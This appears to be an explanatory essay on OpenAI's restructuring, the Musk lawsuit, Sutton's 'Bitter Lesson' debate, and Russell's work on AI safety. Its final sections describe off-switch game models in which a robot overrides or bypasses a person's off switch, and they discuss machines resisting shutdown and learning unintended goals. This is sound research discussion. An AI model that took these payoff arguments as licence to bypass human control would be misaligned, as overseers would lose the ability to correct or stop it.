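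The Foundation got about 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing. The filing valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. By the same valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth about $146 billion, compared with the $92 billion that its caps would have allowed before any annual increases.

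The complaint that the cap was too high to matter may have been true of the first round, but the later caps were low enough to cost Microsoft a lot of money. The critics who feared that OpenAI would move further from its mission were right, because it removed the cap once the cap had become valuable.

Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps entitled investors and employees to $500 billion in total, leaving aside the extra share rights and any later dilution of the Foundation's stake.

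| Total profit OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with stock unless the total exceeds about 1.35 times what the caps allowed. The Foundation may therefore have made a good trade if OpenAI was right in 2025 about a crowded market, but it gave up most of a fortune if Brockman was right in 2019. Hacker News users were still arguing about this in 2026. One called the exchange self-dealing and thought a proper trustee would have held an auction. The commenter who had summarized the trial record replied to such complaints that the nonprofit had put in technology worth around $60 million in 2019 and now held a stake worth about $200 billion.

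The exchange also changes the objection about concentrated power, because if AGI produces a vast profit, about three-quarters of it will now go to investors and employees, leaving the Foundation's leaders less to hand out. They still have authority over the company, since the Foundation kept control after the reorganization, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). So far, little of the money has reached the public. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets, but it started the year with only $14 million on hand, and most of its wealth is in OpenAI stock.

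### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking their commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He had given $38 million to get it started. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and to send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its purpose.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury in Oakland rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), jurors found that Musk had known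 of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. PBS reported that he vowed to appeal.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise, and the verdict does not prove that the 2019 critics were wrong.

The evidence reveals more about motives. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and created one, then walked away when the others would not give him majority ownership and full control. In December 2018 he told them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI was defending itself and chose what to publish, but its account is still good evidence that its leaders were worried about money well before OpenAI LP. The account is also hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony, which Quartz (2026) quoted: "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to."

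Other evidence supports the critics who suspected personal gain. Parts of Brockman's private diary came out in the case, including the question "Financially what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*. Some Hacker News users thought the diary meant he could no longer claim the moral high ground. Another saw nothing wrong with wanting both a billion dollars and a better world.

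A person can want both money and the mission, and OpenAI could have needed billions for computers regardless of what its founders hoped to earn. Its 2019 rules allowed for mixed motives by barring board members with a financial stake from votes where money and mission conflicted. The diary doesn't show that anyone broke those rules, but it does show why the critics were right to care about who voted as well as the size of the profit cap.

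Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI said it had confidentially filed papers for a possible stock market listing. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had not decided on the timing.

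## Would more computing power be enough, and what if it was?

Two days after OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which it created partly to pay for computing power, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His essay did not mention OpenAI, but if he was right, money spent on computers would do more for AI than clever ideas about how minds work.

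### Sutton's argument

Sutton started from the falling price of computation. Computers hardly change during the few years a research project lasts, so the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what experts know about the problem. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available.

Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but later limits the program's progress. Working on it takes time away from methods that use more computation, and it tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Search (trying out many possible moves or solutions) and learning (adjusting a program from data or experience) can use almost any amount of computation. Breakthroughs therefore eventually come from scaling them up, often to the dismay of people who had relied on expertise.

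He gave four cases. The chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game complained that people didn't play that way. The same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learned from images replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

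These are good examples, but Sutton chose fields where general methods had already won. Notes by the scientist Michael Nielsen include a counterexample from the physicist Kyle Cranmer. Ordinary deep learning was nearly hopeless on some problems in lattice field theory, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact on a grid of points in space and time, but it worked once researchers built in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and thought Sutton's lesson applied more where people's knowledge of the subject was weak. That limit seems sensible, since physicists know some symmetries exactly but nobody has exact rules for recognizing a cat.

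Sutton did not claim that scaling up the methods of 2019 would lead to AGI, and he gave no timetable. The essayist Gwern set out that stronger view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, arguing that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale nobody has reached yet.

People on Hacker News often treated the two claims as one. In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, an August 2025 thread that the website Frontpage copied, the user joe_the_user listed four things people mean by the lesson. They range from "general methods that scale beat methods that don't" to "language models will reach AGI with just more resources". Sutton's four cases support the first but provide very little evidence about the last.

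### Where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), arguing that human ingenuity was still part of AI but had moved somewhere less visible.

Brooks began with image recognition, one of Sutton's own examples. The best networks were convolutional: people had designed their first layers to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose each network's design and training routine, and collected and labeled millions of images, which Brooks counted as another way of building in human knowledge. Even so, one network classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

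Much of the rest of Brooks's reply was about cost. He said that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He added that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power on a chip, was slowing. He wanted people to compare the total cost of each approach, including the human work.

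The point about convolution has held up poorly. Commenters in 2025 noted that newer vision models, with less built-in knowledge of images, were replacing convolutional networks, much as Sutton would have expected. Brooks was right that costs would rise, but wrong to think this couldn't go on for long. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 each year. If the price of computation had halved every two years, a fixed budget would have bought only about 1.4 times as much each year. Most of the growth therefore came from spending more, which Sutton's premise about cheaper computation leaves out.

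Brooks's point about data has held up better. The Hacker News comments cited here date from July and August 2025, after ChatGPT's release, not from March 2019. In the July thread, *"The Bitter Lesson" is wrong. Well sort of* (GavCo), aabhay wrote that the "harsh reality" behind the bitter lesson was that models trained on uncurated data are essentially garbage, and that AI companies spend billions of dollars on gathering and checking good data. Another user, vineyardmike, answered that companies turned to curation only after they had used up the text that was easy to get. Both can be true, since scaling came first and the human work grew once easily obtained text ran out.

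The two sides also argued about chess. Stockfish, a leading chess program that relied heavily on human chess knowledge, was beaten by Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing itself. Stockfish's developers then added a neural network to their hand-written rules and took back the lead. The user littlestymaar concluded that a team with only computation will lose to one that also has knowledge.

Someone replied that the developers had since deleted the hand-written rules for judging positions because the network no longer needed them. Another user objected that the deleted code had still helped a little, but not enough to justify taking up a quarter of the program. In the August thread, mtlmtlmtlmtl pointed out that Stockfish's search still depends on decades of accumulated tricks, many based on chess knowledge. So Sutton was right about judging positions, but expertise remained in the search,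 the part he thought needed it least.

Some commenters had seen general methods fail in their own workplaces. One described a neural network whose estimates of a parked truck trailer's angle were consistently off by 30 degrees. Colleagues dismissed the suggestion of an older technique, saying deep learning would be better in the long run. Another had watched people train deep networks to find faults in bearings from raw vibration data, although a standard mathematical transform shows the faults much more clearly.

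Sutton's defenders answered that he was describing the whole field over decades, not the best way to build one product today. This is a fair reading of the essay, but it makes the lesson hard to disprove, because whenever a hand-built method wins, they can say that the general one will win later.

Learning can also succeed without much computation. In the August thread, sorenjan described a racing drone that beat the best human pilots using a network with only about 200 parameters, which needed less computation than some of the hand-designed controllers it replaced. Another commenter suspected that it had trained on the same course it raced on. For most engineers, the useful half of the lesson may be to let the program learn, as macawfish argued in July, rather than to buy a bigger computer.

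### GPT-3 and the record since

GPT-3 was a much harder test of scaling than GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The design was nearly the same, and OpenAI still trained the model only to predict the next token. Errors kept falling along the curve that smaller models had followed, although Gwern had thought the gains from size were starting to flatten. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Because OpenAI changed so little else, GPT-3 is unusually clean evidence that more parameters, data and computation can produce new abilities.

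Later models are far more capable, but they don't isolate the effect of scale in the same way. Companies bought more computers while also changing the data, network designs and training methods, including training on people's ratings of a model's answers. The improvement in these models therefore doesn't show how much the extra computing power contributed.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from a small model, they found that those improvements together had made training less than 10 times more efficient. Most of the rest of the gain came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind the GPT models.

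The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. At 2017 training budgets, the estimated gap was about 77 times. The transformer and a later rule for balancing a model's size against its training data together made up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

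This makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from computation and how much from ideas. People had to invent the transformer, as Brooks would point out, but it mattered so much because it made better use of large computers, the quality Sutton told researchers to look for. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

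*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes a way to put results from different tests on one scale, runs into the same difficulty. In its model, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

The paper's main estimate assumes that better algorithms raise b, which helps every model equally. If better algorithms raise k instead, they help the largest models most. Researchers would need to measure the gains at several very different computing budgets to find out which is true, and the paper leaves that to future work.

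Scale may also improve some things more than others. Econlib reassessed Sutton's essay in February 2026 and found that games, language and vision all supported it. It also described an economic model by Joshua Gans in which scaling raises average quality, but the system still makes confident mistakes on questions very close to ones it answers well. Gans's result is theoretical and does not measure how often current systems fail. Econlib concluded that the role of human insight had shifted from encoding intelligence to steering systems that learn, which is close to what Brooks said in 2019.

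A reader, Brent Buckner, replied that better learning algorithms are just what Sutton was asking for, and that AI companies are trying to automate the research that produces them. If they succeed, building AI will still take ingenuity, but less of it will have to come from people, and Brooks's argument will be much weaker.

Sutton himself doubted that language models were a good example of his lesson. In Patel's September 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, he said that the models use massive computation but also depend on human knowledge, in the form of everything people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

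The AI critic Gary Marcus treated this as a change of mind. In *Game over for pure LLMs. Even Rich Sutton has gotten off the bus* (zdw), the Hacker News thread on Marcus's post, Legend2440 complained that Marcus calls neural networks a dead end whatever they achieve. But Sutton's position had not changed much since 2019, when he asked for AI that makes its own discoveries instead of storing the ones people have already made. A model trained to imitate human text fits that description poorly, though companies now also train language models by trial and error.

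### What if machines become capable enough?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, did not expect more computing power to be enough. Rohin Shah, who summarized Russell's book *Human Compatible* (October 2019) for AI safety researchers, reports that Russell thought the bottleneck was algorithms rather than hardware, and that AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in understanding language. But the book's warning applies no matter how machines become capable.

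Russell criticized what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will be wrong somewhere, and a more capable machine will do more damage by pursuing it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (Russell, 2019), an article based on a chapter of the book, he gave the example of social media algorithms that maximize clicks by changing what users want.

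Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that it might understand and carry on anyway, because nobody had included avoiding that trouble in its objective. This seems right, since a program could know that people will object without having any reason to stop.

Russell proposed three principles instead. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behavior. His advice against writing down human preferences by hand somewhat resembles Sutton's advice against doing the same with human knowledge.

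Hacker News left little trace of a discussion of the book beyond the one comment that HN Books lists.

### "Just switch it off"

The most common reply Russell heard from AI researchers was that people could always switch a dangerous machine off. He answered that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct, because it will fail at the objective if it is off.

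*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyzes when a machine would let a person switch it off. A robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to the person, and only the person knows which.

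- Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−60) = −10.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Letting the person decide is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = +20, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

A robot that wants what is best for the person therefore leaves the switch working. If U is the action's value to the person, then

incentive to defer = expected value if the person decides − the larger of (expected U) and 0

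Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, when the person chooses rationally, this incentive to ask is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, and zero if the robot is already certain.

The result depends heavily on the person choosing well. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, letting them decide is worth 20 − 50e, so above an error rate of 40% the robot does better to switch itself off. A more confident robot should tolerate fewer errors. If it is 90% sure that the action is worth +40, acting at once is worth +30 and deferring is worth 36 − 42e, so it should override anyone who is wrong more than one time in seven. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

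More uncertainty makes a robot more willing to defer, but designers can't add as much as they like, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The loss gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

The robot's uncertainty also has to be of the right kind. Rohin Shah describes an objection from Ryan Carey, who showed that a robot with mistaken beliefs about what people want may ignore its off switch when people need it most. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a robot which has learned all it can will stop deferring and act on its best guess. Shah replied that by then the robot should know that people don't want to die, unless its starting assumptions were badly wrong. Russell's safeguard was that the robot should never completely rule out any possibility about human preferences. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation.

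The person in the original game also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), again co-authored by Russell, drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

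| Value of running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the person's interests exactly, helping a perfectly rational person, should sometimes bypass the switch. Garber and colleagues found that giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less in some cases.

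All of these models assume that designers can give a machine the goal of serving people. Rohin Shah thought that powerful AI might come from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell expected, and that OpenAI's and DeepMind's research implicitly rested on this belief. If so, designers would face a further problem called inner alignment, which is that a system that does well in training may have learned a different goal from the one they trained it on. Scaling up learning could therefore produce very capable machines without giving anyone a reliable way to make them uncertain and deferential, as Russell proposed.
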